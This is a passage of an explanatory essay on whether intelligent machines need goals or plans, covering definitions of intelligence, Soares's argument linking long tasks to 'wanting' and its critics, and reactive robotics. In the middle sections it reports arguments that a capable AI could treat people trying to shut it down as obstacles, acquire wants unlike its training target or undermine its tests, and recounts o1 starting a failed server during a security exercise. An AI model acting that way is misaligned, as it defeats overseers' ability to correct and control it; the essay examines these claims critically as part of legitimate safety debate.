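Sutton goes further than Dennett, saying that having a goal depends on a system's relationship with an observer and isn't really a property of the system itself. By that standard, a chess program could lose its goal, and therefore its intelligence, when its opponent reads its code, even though it would play exactly as before. Dennett held that the intentional stance works because behaviour contains real patterns that someone who knew only the physics would miss. His version suits a question about what machines need, because the answer shouldn't depend on the observer.

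In 1890, the psychologist William James compared an air bubble with a frog, in an example that Sutton retold in 2001. A bubble that rises into an upturned jar of water stays there, but a frog in the same position keeps trying until it finds a way around the jar. James's criterion for a mind was that it reaches a fixed end by varying means. This criterion can be applied by observing behaviour alone, and it resembles what the AI researcher Nate Soares calls wanting in the behaviourist sense.

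By the 2016 definition, it is hard to deny that language models have goals. A programmer who asks one to fix a bug will predict its output far better by assuming that it is trying to fix the bug than by following billions of multiplications. Sutton could reply that it is better to describe the model as writing what a person would write. Usually the two descriptions lead to the same prediction, because the person would be trying to fix the bug too. The predictions differ when most people would make the same mistake. Imitation explains the model's behaviour better if it also makes that mistake, while the goal is a better explanation if it reliably avoids such mistakes. The result could well differ between a model that has only learned to predict text and one that trainers have also rewarded for working code.

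### Rewards that a tester sets

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter gathered about 70 informal definitions. The same two computer scientists, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, then took the essential features of several well-known definitions and expressed them mathematically. They summarise the result as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent with policy π has the score:

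Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate. In each one, the agent receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, so an agent that can expect a reward of 0.9 in it adds about 0.0009 to its score. With a 20-bit program, the weight falls to about one in a million. Nobody can calculate the whole score because there is no general way to prove that a program is the shortest, as McCarthy mentions.

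In this formula, the goal is part of the environment, and whoever specifies the environment decides what earns a reward. In a practical test, that is the tester. The formula describes the agent only by its policy, so two robots that always act alike get the same score, even if one looks up its moves and the other plans them. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It plans by weighing every computable environment that fits its experience and choosing the action with the highest expected reward. But no computer could run AIXI, and any other mechanism with the same behaviour would get the same score.

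An agent can score lower because it has fixed goals of its own. Suppose a robot is excellent at delivering parcels but takes every one to the library. It scores zero in an environment that rewards only deliveries to the office. To do well across many environments, an agent must find out what each one rewards and pursue that.

Sutton also expresses goals as rewards. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), he said that a system with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". But *Goals and the Structure of Experience* cites theoretical work suggesting that rewards cannot fully express every goal. Suppose a robot makes one trip in the morning and one in the afternoon, and must use the same door, left or right, for both. If the reward for each trip depends only on the time of day and the door, there are four possible rewards. A left-left day and a right-right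 day together earn each of the four once, and so do a left-right day and a right-left day. The two pairs therefore have the same total, so no choice of rewards can make both permitted days score higher than both forbidden ones.

The difficulty disappears if the afternoon's reward can depend on the morning's door. Legg and Hutter's environments can express this goal because their rewards can depend on the whole history.

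### Learning instead of achievement

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a machine can be good at achieving goals without being intelligent. A programmer can write in the answers, or a trainer can supply unlimited practice, and the machine may still be unable to handle anything new. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the new tasks.

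By this definition, the two parcel robots could differ in intelligence even when they make identical deliveries, because the planner can work out routes to a new room, while the table only stores the engineer's skill.

Goals are less central to Chollet's formal account than to McCarthy's definition, but they still play a part. Each task in the account has a rule for scoring performance, because skill requires a standard of success. The standard is part of the task, and the system doesn't have to represent it explicitly or use a planner to meet it.

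### Whose goals must they be?

Even under McCarthy's definition, an intelligent machine may not need goals of its own. A butler can be intelligent in serving an employer's goals, such as hosting a dinner party. Sutton could hardly disagree, since he told Patel that the reward function is "arbitrary" and might be winning for a chess player or getting nuts for a squirrel. In one of his lists of principles, he describes reward as a number that the agent receives from outside.

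McCarthy defined intelligence in terms of the ability to achieve goals, and a machine can have an ability without using it, just as a sleeping locksmith can still have the ability to open locks. A machine waiting for instructions could therefore be intelligent without trying to do anything, so Sutton's claim that an intelligent system must *have* goals is stronger than the definition he relies on.

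But the example of the butler doesn't show that a machine can do without goals while it works. Once the employer has asked for dinner for eight people, the butler tries to provide it, and goes to another fishmonger if the nearest has sold out. In the behavioural sense, the butler has that goal until dinner is served, and a language model may similarly have a goal while it works on a task given in a prompt. Butlers also have goals of their own, such as keeping their jobs, so the example can't show what a servant without goals of its own would be like.

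A chess engine that only gives advice is a better example. It can list the best moves for either side, and a person can choose among them, even with the aim of losing to a child. The engine supplies much of the ability to achieve a goal that the person sets. This fits McCarthy's phrase "the computational part", since the part that computes need not be the part that has the goal. The engine still searches for strong moves, which is a goal in the behavioural sense, though a narrower one than winning the game.

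### What can a definition settle?

A definition can settle how people use a word. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that some artificial systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Sutton thinks language models cover only part of intelligence. He and Chen's group could agree on every task these systems can perform and still disagree about what to call them.

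The question can be asked without the word "intelligent" by describing what the machine does, for example whether a machine that can do all the work of a research chemist needs goals. McCarthy's definition doesn't answer that question. If the machine had no goals, he could refuse to call it intelligent, but it would still make the same discoveries.

Definitions can also mislead when "goal" changes meaning partway through an argument. If McCarthy's definition is correct, and having a goal means what Sutton said in 2016, then any machine that achieves goals intelligently has goals. It doesn't follow that such a machine would resist being switched off, since a thermostat has a goal in the 2016 sense and doesn't resist.

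Sutton has a further argument that doesn't depend on the definition. In 2001 he proposed that a machine can build up knowledge and keep it correct only as far as it can check that knowledge without human help. Otherwise people have to find the errors, and the machine's knowledge can't grow beyond what they can monitor. His example was a robot that identifies something as a doorway but can't pass through it. If the robot doesn't detect the failure, it will keep making the same mistake.

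A failed prediction is enough to reveal that mistake, without any reward. But Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed also argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent can't learn everything about it. Something must determine which predictions are worth making and which mistakes are worth correcting. A goal could do this, and anyone who thinks a machine can keep learning without one needs to explain what else could.

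## Do long and unpredictable tasks require a system that plans?

Another argument starts from the tasks people want advanced AI to do, such as engineering projects that take years and go wrong in unforeseen ways, and doesn't depend on how anyone defines intelligence. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, made this argument in November 2023 in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Some people had said that language models didn't seem to want anything, and asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. Soares answered that these models were also bad at long tasks, and that the two observations were more or less the same fact.

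Soares uses "wanting" in what he calls the behaviourist sense. A system wants an outcome in this sense if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever happens inside it. He borrows an example from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably talk about its goals, even if they didn't know how it worked.

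### From surprises to wanting

Soares called his post vague and didn't number his premises. One step, about the size of plans, comes from an earlier comment of his on *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue that discusses an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Put together, the argument is:

1. Long tasks in the real world meet surprises that nobody can list beforehand.
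2. A plan that already contained the right response to every surprise would be too large to write down and would take too long to work out.
3. So a system that does such tasks reliably must choose many of its actions after it sees what has happened.
4. These choices lead to success only if they keep returning to the same target. A system that took up a new target at each obstacle would rarely reach the one it started with.
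5. A system that keeps returning to one target despite many kinds of obstacle wants it in the behaviourist sense.
6. Therefore, a system that reliably does long and unpredictable tasks wants something in this sense.

A small calculation illustrates the second premise. Suppose a research project consists of 20 experiments, each with three possible results, and the best next experiment depends on all the results so far. There are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences of results. A complete plan must specify one first experiment, three second experiments (one for each result of the first), nine third experiments, and so on, which adds up to about 1.7 billion decisions. At a minute each, they would take about 3,300 years. A scientist who decides again after each result makes only 20 decisions, because she chooses experiments only for the results that actually occur. Doubling the project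 to 40 experiments doubles the number of decisions she makes but squares the number of possible sequences, to about 12 billion billion.

Some trees can be made much smaller, however. If the best next experiment depends only on how often each result has occurred, not on the order, 1,540 decisions cover the whole 20-experiment project. Soares's comment contains a partial answer. A surprising result may force scientists to rethink what they are studying, and anyone writing the plan in advance would have to do that rethinking for every possible result, including the ones that never happen. In his view, including someone who can reason is a way of compressing a plan, because that person can carry out a short instruction such as "Do some science and digest the results", which would be no use to someone who couldn't reason.

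He didn't claim that every hard problem is like this. In the same comment, he said that an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer.

### What follows about planning

The first three premises support the conclusion that something must choose in light of new events, but they don't show that it chooses by planning.

Suppose the 20 experiments test doses of a drug on cells, and each dose does nothing, works, or kills the cells. A laboratory could raise the dose if it did nothing, lower it if the cells died, and repeat it if it worked. Toxicologists use similar rules. This one-sentence rule covers all 3.5 billion sequences of results, and it usually reaches a working dose whether it starts high or low. By Soares's definition, a machine that follows the rule wants a working dose, at least to a small degree. But the machine doesn't plan, because it never predicts what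 a dose will do.

The rule works because the surprises all have the same form. If the incubator fails and the cells die at every dose, the machine will keep lowering the dose. Soares is interested in systems that would notice the incubator failure, and a short rule that handles broken incubators, mislabelled samples and a supplier's bankruptcy is much harder to imagine. Planning is therefore a plausible way to handle very varied obstacles, but this doesn't prove it is the only one. Whether stored or trained responses could do the same depends on how well they carry over to situations their makers never considered.

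The argument also doesn't establish where the target comes from. The machine could have acquired it in training, or a person could have typed it in shortly before the task.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, raised this second gap in the discussion under the post. Suppose a system is good at identifying which action would produce the most X. He suggested testing whether it wants X by asking it which action would produce the most Y. If it answers that question just as well, it may want neither X nor Y and only be good at predicting the results of actions.

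Someone in the discussion objected to this by quoting Soares's earlier comment about the size of plans. But that comment is an objection only to asking for a complete plan once, at the start. Another participant replied that people could ask again after every event which action would now do the most for X. In the research project, that would mean 20 questions. If the laboratory switched from malaria to tuberculosis after the tenth experiment, the eleventh question would mention tuberculosis, and nothing in the system would pull it back towards malaria.

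Christiano accepted that language models already adapt to obstacles when someone asks them to achieve something. He objected that the larger argument for worrying about AI uses "want" in two senses. In the first, any system that people use to complete a long task wants the result by definition. Wanting of this kind is common and may be harmless, since "you can control what it wants by giving it a different prompt". In the second, wanting would lead a system to undermine its tests, and people can't change what it wants so easily.

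Soares also makes a more worrying claim, that what a system wants may differ from what its makers trained it to pursue. Evolution, he says, favoured humans who left many descendants, but humans ended up wanting good meals and friends who admired them, and then invented birth control. He warns that a system that excels at getting around obstacles would treat people who try to shut it down as one more obstacle. He said he had given even less argument for this mismatch between training and wanting than for the link between wanting and long tasks, and that link can hold even if the warning is wrong.

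Christiano's objection is mostly about goals, and it leaves a large role for planning. The obvious way to find the action that does most for X is to predict the results of several actions and compare them. The system he describes could plan very well while taking a new goal from each question.

### Is controllable wanting still wanting?

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, defended Soares by arguing that wanting is a matter of degree. He thought language models do want things when suitably trained and prompted, and want more when they run inside a *scaffold*, ordinary software that calls a model repeatedly and gives it tools, memory and a task. He expected future systems to want things to a greater degree.

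He also denied that a want must be hidden or hard to change. He agreed that a system would be very safe if it wanted only what its prompt specified and people could read its reasoning, but he said it would still want something. He preferred to establish first that doing long tasks goes with having wants, and to argue afterwards about whether people could control those wants.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought this conceded too much to count as a defence of the post. In the language-model agents of 2023, people wrote the prompts and the scaffold and could read the intermediate goals in the model's written reasoning. He compared the model to an employee who thinks only about the present task, and whose manager cares about the long term and keeps redirecting them. Together they can reach a distant target that the employee never thinks about. He added that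 this might stop being true if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning instead of from imitating people or from human engineering. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning, so his example is less reassuring for newer agents, though only tests on those agents can show what goals they have.

Part of this dispute is about which system people mean. The language model alone may have no target that persists when the prompt changes, but the model, the scaffold and the stored task together may pursue one target for weeks. Soares's argument applies to whatever does the long task, which here is the combined system, so it can't show that the neural network inside has a lasting goal.

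### Chess programs, oracles and assistants

Soares used a chess program as an example of wanting, because a program that wins however its opponent moves is reliably steering the board towards checkmate. One critic answered that the program does nothing if someone flips the board over, swaps the pieces or refuses to make its moves for it. The critic argued that either the program wants to win, and knowing what a machine wants is very little help in predicting what it will do in the world, or it doesn't want to, and a machine can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

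Soares could reply that his definition of wanting depends on the variety of obstacles a machine overcomes. The chess program overcomes any obstacle that takes the form of a legal move and no others, so by his definition it wants checkmate only within a very narrow range. This reply makes his claim more precise but also weaker, because how much a machine must want depends on which obstacles its task contains. A long task with a narrow range of obstacles may require a machine to want its goal only in this narrow sense.

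Other critics asked why an oracle couldn't do long tasks by giving advice. It might supply the design for a fusion power plant, say how to get the materials and explain how to run the project. During training, one of them added, an oracle can't change the data it learns from, so training has no obvious reason to give it a wish to change the world. Soares's earlier comment lists four things an oracle might return when someone asks it for a plan in a chaotic situation:

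- a report that it found no plan
- a report that it ran out of memory or time
- a plan that involves building or running some other system that reasons as events unfold
- a request for continual observations, to which it will respond with one action at a time.

The first two are useless. In the third, the new system has to cope with surprises, and in the fourth the oracle does, so calling it an oracle makes little difference. In chess, for example, an oracle can't write down a whole winning game in advance unless it can predict the opponent's replies. Even if each prediction is 98 per cent certain, the chance that 40 in a row are right is about 45 per cent.

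The fourth output is the arrangement that Soares's critics recommend, in which people ask the system for the next action after every event. Both sides agree that this system could do the task, but they disagree about whether it would want anything that matters.

Soares's list also matters less for tasks that involve few surprises while the machine is working. One participant suggested that an AI might design a rocket in a single pass, after which human engineers would build a prototype, find out what they had left out of the specification, and ask again. The project would still have to recover from failures, but the engineers would handle that. A very good design, however, may require trying ideas and seeing how they fail, if only in the designer's head. If so, the machine would still need something like planning, though only for the length of one design.

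Another objection is that a system could be able to pursue goals without having one of its own. People can work towards almost any goal for as long as they choose without devoting their lives to it. Likewise, an assistant could use a powerful search for each request without having a master plan. A defender of Soares answered that a person who can explain how to destroy the world may not want to destroy it, but must want something, perhaps to answer a question and to please whoever asked. He expected that an AI that could answer sufficiently hard and varied questions would also want something. But people, like the butler, already have goals of their own, so their example can't settle whether being able to pursue goals requires having one.

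Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed with the post's central observation in a December 2024 review. He wrote that investors who complain that AI can't yet run a company and people who are relieved that it doesn't doggedly pursue goals are describing the same limitation, which developers are working to remove. But he thought the post was unclear about what it was arguing against and ignored the real counterarguments. One is that an AI might also have a desire to act with integrity that is strong enough to override its other aims.

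### The argument in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in "Learning to Want", a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the book's website, they summarise the chapter's claim that AIs will usually end up wanting something if developers make them capable enough. By "wanting" they again mean behaviour, not feelings, but they now include anticipating obstacles, which the 2023 definition didn't require. A machine that follows the dosing rule adapts to obstacles without anticipating any, so the newer description comes closer to planning.

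*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* asks whether an AI could cure Alzheimer's disease without persistence, strategy and experiments of its own. It answers "possibly", since some simple drug might work and future AIs might have better intuitions about drugs than people do. It considers cancer more likely to need a persistent, strategic AI, and ageing more likely still. The paper predicts that harder problems are more likely to require planning, but it doesn't identify a point at which planning becomes unavoidable.

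They also describe an incident with OpenAI's model o1 as early evidence. In a computer security exercise, the server that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model found a way to start it and got the secret text. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that OpenAI had trained o1 to solve puzzles in general, not to hack. The incident is a good example of a system getting around an obstacle its testers hadn't planned, but it is poor evidence that the system had a goal of its own, because the testers had told it to find the secret text. Yet the site's page *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, about the AI in the book's fictional story, describes the chapter as covering AIs that "pursue their own ends".

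*The Road to Wanting*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, discusses how wanting relates to planning. It starts with a thermostat, which predicts nothing and will run the heater indefinitely if its thermometer sticks at 67°F. It then describes a digger wasp studied by the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre. The wasp leaves a cricket at the entrance to her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to fetch the cricket. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He reported getting this result 40 times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp skipped the inspection after two or three repetitions.

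The second wasp seems to have learned from failure, but Yudkowsky and Soares admit that she might only have had another if-then rule for getting out of loops. This makes it hard to infer planning from persistence, since an animal that overcomes a new kind of obstacle could always be following a rule for that obstacle.

They argue that the rules become less worthwhile, compared with planning, as the obstacles multiply. They compare a driver who has memorised "sharp left at the gas station" with one who has learned the map, much like the two parcel robots. They think even small steps from memorised directions towards a map gave animals an evolutionary advantage. If flexibility had brought no benefit until animals reached human intelligence, they argue, mice would have kept brains that were as small as a spider's and used as little energy. This is a reasonable argument that some planning is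 useful well below the human level, but a weaker one that planning is necessary. A mouse's larger brain could also hold more learned habits or process what it sees in more detail.

Evidence from animals may also be a poor guide to machines. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) thinks biological evolution has shaped people's intuitions about intelligence, because it produced every intelligence they have known. An animal that didn't persist in finding food left no descendants, but engineers can keep using an AI that stops after each answer because it is useful to them. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that companies will pay for AIs that finish difficult work without help, and so will select for persistence too. That would explain why AIs become persistent, but it wouldn't show that every difficult task requires persistence.

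### A prediction about novels

Christiano wanted Soares to name a task that AI couldn't do until it wanted things. Soares had mentioned long series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing as something AI did badly. Christiano didn't see why that would require wanting, since a writer can decide what will happen, note it down, and then put in the hints. (This method does use a plan, but the plan can be in a file that anyone can read and change.)

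Another participant gave a 70 per cent chance that by 1 December 2025 AI would write novels that won at least half of their comparisons with novels picked at random from a typical American bookshop. The judges would be people who didn't know which novels were by AI, or language models that agreed with such people at least 70 per cent of the time on similar tasks. If this happened, he was 85 per cent confident that an AI about as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. A critic replied that the whole disagreement was about whether the AI would be that tool-like, and asked how anyone would measure it.

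It is unclear whether the first part came true, because settling it requires a blinded comparison of whole novels. A win would also have been weak evidence about Soares's argument, because although a novel is long, nothing interferes with the manuscript while the author writes. A better test would give an AI a task of several weeks, introduce obstacles its makers hadn't prepared it for, and change the goal in its instructions halfway through. If the AI overcame the obstacles and switched to the new goal without resistance, it would have the ability Soares describes and the kind of want Christiano thinks people can control.

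## Can a machine act intelligently without representing goals or plans?

Soares's argument implies that a system must keep making choices as events unfold, but not that it must make them in any particular way. In the mid-1980s, several AI researchers built machines that chose what to do from moment to moment, without making plans. Until then, according to *Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman 1989), the field had taken for granted that activity comes from making and executing plans.

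### Robots built in layers

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, objected to the usual robot design, in which one part sees, another builds a world model, another plans and another moves. If any part fails, the robot does nothing useful. Even if every part works, the world may have changed by the time the robot acts. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he described robots built in layers, one for each activity. Each layer connects sensors to motors, and engineers get one layer working in a real building before they add the next.

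One of his robots had a ring of twelve sonar sensors and three layers. The bottom layer avoids collisions. Every second, the sonars measure the distance to surrounding objects. The layer treats each object as if it were pushing the robot away, adds up the pushes and moves the robot accordingly. It stops the robot if something is straight ahead. With this layer alone, the robot sits in an open space until someone walks towards it, then retreats.

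The next layer makes the robot wander. About every ten seconds it picks a random direction, combines it with the pushes from the bottom layer, and sends the result to the motors in place of the bottom layer's command.

The top layer makes the robot explore by finding a distant open place and replacing the random direction with one that leads there. The bottom layer still steers the robot around chairs and people, so the top layer tracks how far the robot has strayed and corrects its course until it arrives.

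Brooks argued that such a robot does better to use the world as its own model. A stored model takes work to build and goes out of date, as the parcel robot's list did when builders bricked up a door. A robot that needs to know whether a door is open can look at it instead. He also thought that observers who see a central plan in such a robot are reading it into a collection of competing behaviours.

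Herbert, a robot that Jonathan Connell built in Brooks's laboratory, collected empty drink cans without representing goals or plans. Its arm began to reach when its wheels stopped turning, and its hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between the fingers. If a person put a can into the hand, the hand closed and the robot carried the can away as if it had found it. A robot following a fixed plan would have needed a special provision for being handed a can.

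Brooks also wanted AI to follow the path of evolution, as Jordanous (2020) explains in a retrospective on the paper. Brooks estimated that evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, but only about 450 million more to produce people. He inferred that moving around and reacting to the world was the hard part, and that reasoning would be fairly simple once a machine could do that. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, a reply to Brooks, Kirsh (1991) offers another explanation for the speed of the last steps, which is that language let people pass on what they had learned much faster than genes could.

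These robots are good evidence that a machine can get around an office without a plan, but weaker evidence that it can do so without representations. The exploring layer stores the direction of the robot's destination. This would count as an explicit goal on Steiner's definition, because a distinct structure has the function of carrying it. Kirsh similarly points out that the robots contain many wires whose signals vary with things in the world. He thinks Brooks is really arguing against symbols that a system can combine and reason with.

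### Pengi and the bees

Two other researchers at MIT, Philip Agre and David Chapman, tried the idea on a faster task. In the video game Pengo, the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. Penguins and bees can both kick a block, which slides until it hits something and kills any bee or penguin in its way. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program that plays the game with "apparently planful activity" but no explicit model of the world.

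*What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) works through a position in which no block is in line with the bee. The penguin can kick a certain block to the right, where another block will stop it directly above the bee, and then kick it down. A planner would produce four steps: go to the left of the block, kick it, go to the top of the block, kick it again. It would also have to keep checking that the bee hadn't moved and that no other bee had disturbed the blocks.

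Pengi may make the same four moves without storing the sequence. Its visual system looks for particular arrangements on the screen, and its circuits connect each arrangement to an action. When Pengi detects a block that could slide into line with another, it sends the penguin to kick the first block. Once that block has stopped above the bee, Pengi detects that it is in line with the bee and that nothing is between them, so the penguin kicks it again. Pengi makes this last kick because it would probably kill the bee, whereas the planner makes it because it has reached step four. Pengi would do the same if the block had slid there by accident.

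In *Situated Activity*, Spector illustrates the same idea with a penguin escaping from a bee. A programmer could write a loop that tells the penguin to run from the bee until it hits a wall, kick through the wall and start again. Two rules can have the same effect: run when something is chasing you, and kick through any wall you run into. The penguin will run and kick repeatedly, although neither rule specifies repetition.

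Pengi also represents things by their relation to itself. It can keep track of "the bee I am chasing", which may be a different bee a few seconds later, without giving each bee a permanent name. One rule therefore covers every bee. This is still a representation, and it has a purpose built into it, since it applies to a bee only while Pengi is chasing that bee.

Chapman later built Blockhead, which copies a stack of lettered blocks. He wrote it to answer a critic who thought that Pengi was a kind of universal plan, a complete set of responses to every situation, and that such plans would be impossibly large. Chapman ran Blockhead on 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways. Its central circuit had only 152 logic gates. The program keeps a few visual markers on the scene, such as one on the block it is copying and another on the top of the new stack. To find the next block, it looks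 for one with the right letter, then moves any blocks on top of it to the table without recording what they are. Nearly all the differences between the arrangements are irrelevant to its next move, so it never represents them.

Blockhead also has a goal that is outside the machine and easy to change. It copies whichever stack is furthest to the right, so a person can give it a new word to spell by building a different stack there. As with Cummins's directions to his house, part of the information is in the surroundings.

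Neither program shows that looking ahead is useless. Agre and Chapman say that Pengi does take the future into account, because it looks for arrangements that predict what will happen. But they worked out many of the connections between arrangements and outcomes themselves when they designed its circuits. Pengi often did silly things in situations they hadn't wired it for, and they expected that a harder version of the game might sometimes require a plan.

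### The photocopier

Plans may also control people's behaviour less than they seem to. Suchman (1985) investigated this in *Plans and Situated Actions* by studying people using a large photocopier at Xerox, where she worked as an anthropologist. The copier's "expert help system" treated each user as someone carrying out a plan, such as making two-sided copies from a book. It displayed the instruction for each step and moved on when it detected that the user had completed the step.

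The help system could detect little more than pressed buttons and changes in the copier's state. It couldn't hear two users agreeing that they were confused. Sometimes a mistake left the copier in a state the program expected, so the program displayed the next instruction. The users took this as a sign that all was well. At other times they had done everything correctly but thought an instruction meant they had made a mistake.

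Suchman compares a plan to a map. A map can leave out most of the landscape because the traveller can see it, but the traveller has to work out which hill the map shows. In the book based on the study, she describes a canoeist who studies a set of rapids and decides to keep left, pass between two rocks and then cut right. Once in the water, the canoeist responds to the current with trained skill. The plan helps by putting the canoeist in a good position to use that skill.

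Agre and Chapman tested a similar idea on the streets of Boston. They gave three people who didn't know the area one-sentence directions to a subway station. The directions left out a detour around a fence and named a street that had no sign nearby, but all three found the station. A machine that executed instructions literally would have needed far longer directions.

These studies support the claim that plans don't determine every action. They don't show that people act without plans, since the canoeist and the subway passengers all used one, and they are even weaker evidence that people act without goals. Suchman's favourite example is a navigator from the Pacific islands of Truk, who sets off without a charted course and responds to the wind, waves and stars. But she quotes a description in which he can point to his destination at any moment, which requires a goal and some way of keeping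 track of where it is.

### Where reacting runs out

Kirsh makes the best case for Brooks's position before attacking it. Many tasks resemble a jigsaw puzzle, in which the player must notice the right details but needn't think ahead, because a correctly placed piece never prevents another from fitting. A machine can do such tasks by reacting, as long as it can perceive enough to choose each action and no choice leaves it stuck later.

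He lists several kinds of activity that don't meet these conditions. Someone dealing with other people often has to predict what they will do. Someone preparing for an unseen danger has nothing to react to. A cook following a new recipe must apply a general description to a particular kitchen. Even making tea for guests requires enough cups and a tray that will stay stable on the way to the parlour.

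Recovering from mistakes is also difficult. A robot that takes a wrong turn can go back only if it recognises where it has been, and a corridor looks different from the other direction. When the usual repairs don't fix a radio, an experienced repairer thinks about how it works and what could cause the fault, but a machine with a fixed list of repairs has to give up.

Kirsh's examples support the use of concepts more strongly than they support planning. He acknowledges that people can use concepts without an elaborate world model when they remember a similar case or take advice. Part of his argument for concepts is that nobody knew another way to produce some abilities. For instance, he doubted that a robot that recognizes cola cans by their red streaks and shiny circles could learn to pick up a coffee cup without higher-level representations. Engineers have since trained networks to handle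 many kinds of object without programming the concepts into them, but those networks may still have learned something like the representations Kirsh thought necessary.

Experience with larger reactive systems supports part of his criticism. *Behaviour networks*, which Pattie Maes developed at MIT, choose among many small modules, each of which performs one action under certain conditions. *Pronomes in Behavior Nets* points out that the original version has no variables, so it needs a separate "move to" module for each destination. An action that serves many purposes may therefore require too many modules to be practical. Chapman admitted that Pengi worked in only one domain, didn't improve with practice and couldn't cope with some new situations, though he blamed the program and not the approach.

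Roboticists gradually brought maps back. In Brooks's laboratory, Maja Matarić built Toto, a robot that recorded landmarks as it wandered so that it could return to one on request. Brooks later co-founded iRobot, whose early Roomba vacuum cleaners sold in the millions even though they had no map and cleaned a floor by bouncing around it. In 2015 the company introduced a Roomba that mapped the house, which let it clean in orderly rows and resume where it had stopped to recharge. The Roomba shows that a machine can do a useful job without a map, and why engineers add one when efficiency matters.

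Many roboticists settled on a combination in which a planner decides the overall course of action, reactive skills control the motors, and a middle layer chooses which skills to run. Chapman thought such hybrids united the worst features of both approaches, because planning took so much computation and reactive systems looked ahead so little. This was too pessimistic, since in 1999 a NASA program that combined a planner with a fast executive controlled the spacecraft Deep Space 1 for several days. The hybrids show that planning is practical and useful, but they can't show that it is indispensable. Jonathan Richens and colleagues later used a theorem to challenge Brooks's view, but the theorem is about world models, not planning.

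### A goal that exists only in the specification

In the 1980s, Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling of the research institute SRI International took a position between Brooks and the planners. They agreed that a robot could run on a simple circuit, but thought its designer should reason explicitly about goals and knowledge.

They defined knowledge without mentioning symbols. A part *x* of a machine carries the information that *p* when it has the value *v* if:

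*p* is true in every possible situation in which *x* = *v*

Suppose a parcel robot has a switch that turns on when the robot enters the workshop and off when it leaves. If the robot can't enter or leave without the switch changing, the switch being on carries the information that the robot is in the workshop, even though the machine contains no sentence stating this. This definition of information depends on what can happen in the building, so the switch stops carrying the information if people sometimes pick the robot up and move it. Kaelbling and Rosenschein later extended the theory to machines whose information is only probable.

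Kaelbling's program Gapps, which she described in 1988, does something similar for goals. The designer writes down a goal and some rules for breaking it into simpler ones. For the parcel robot, they might be:

- To get the parcel to the office, put it down if you are holding it in the office. If you are holding it elsewhere, get to the office. If you aren't holding it, get hold of it.
- To get to the office from the hall, go to the workshop. To get there from the workshop, go through the office door.

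The compiler combines these rules into direct links between conditions and actions, such as "if you are in the hall with a parcel, go to the workshop". It then turns the links into a circuit that responds within a fixed time. GPS broke goals into subgoals while it solved a problem, but Gapps does so before the robot is switched on. The result could be the office column of the parcel robot's table.

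This robot's goal is written in the designer's specification, which can stay on another computer. The running robot has the goal only in the behavioural sense. By Cummins's criteria it doesn't represent the goal, because no state inside it encodes where the parcel should end up. If the address changes, the designer has to edit the specification and compile it again.

The designer can avoid this by specifying a more general goal, such as taking each parcel to the address on its label. The compiled robot then needs internal state to hold the address, as the robot with two columns does. Its general tendency to deliver parcels to their addresses is still only in the wiring. How much of a goal a machine represents therefore depends partly on how much of the goal has to change while the machine runs.

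This approach helps anyone who worries about hidden goals, because the specification is readable and the designer can sometimes prove that the circuit meets it. But someone has to write the rules and foresee the conditions they must cover. A trained network has no such specification of its behaviour.

### Testing a rat for a goal

The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* calls the pursuit of goals over long periods the defining feature of animal behaviour. But a layered robot that keeps heading for an open space also pursues something, so pursuit alone does not show that an animal represents a goal. To find out whether it does, researchers need a case in which a represented goal and a stored response would lead to different actions.

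Adams and Dickinson's experiment with nauseated rats creates such a case, and psychologists call the method *outcome devaluation*. Suppose one press in ten brings a pellet, and a pellet is worth 10 units to a hungry rat. Through practice, a rat could come to store a value of 1 for pressing. If nausea then reduces the value of a pellet to zero, this stored value stays at 1, because the rat wasn't pressing when it became ill. A rat that represents the pellet as the result of pressing can instead work out the value of a press when it needs it:

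value of pressing = chance of a pellet × present value of a pellet = 0.1 × 0 = 0

It should therefore press less from the start of the test, as the rats with moderate training did. The lever has to be disconnected during the test because otherwise a rat could press it, taste the pellet and learn from experience that pressing is now a bad idea.

The experimenters also had to rule out that nausea made the rats dislike the whole chamber. They gave each rat two foods, one it earned by pressing a lever and one it got regardless of what it did. Rats made ill after the earned food pressed less than rats made ill after the free food, so the effect depends on which food the lever produces.

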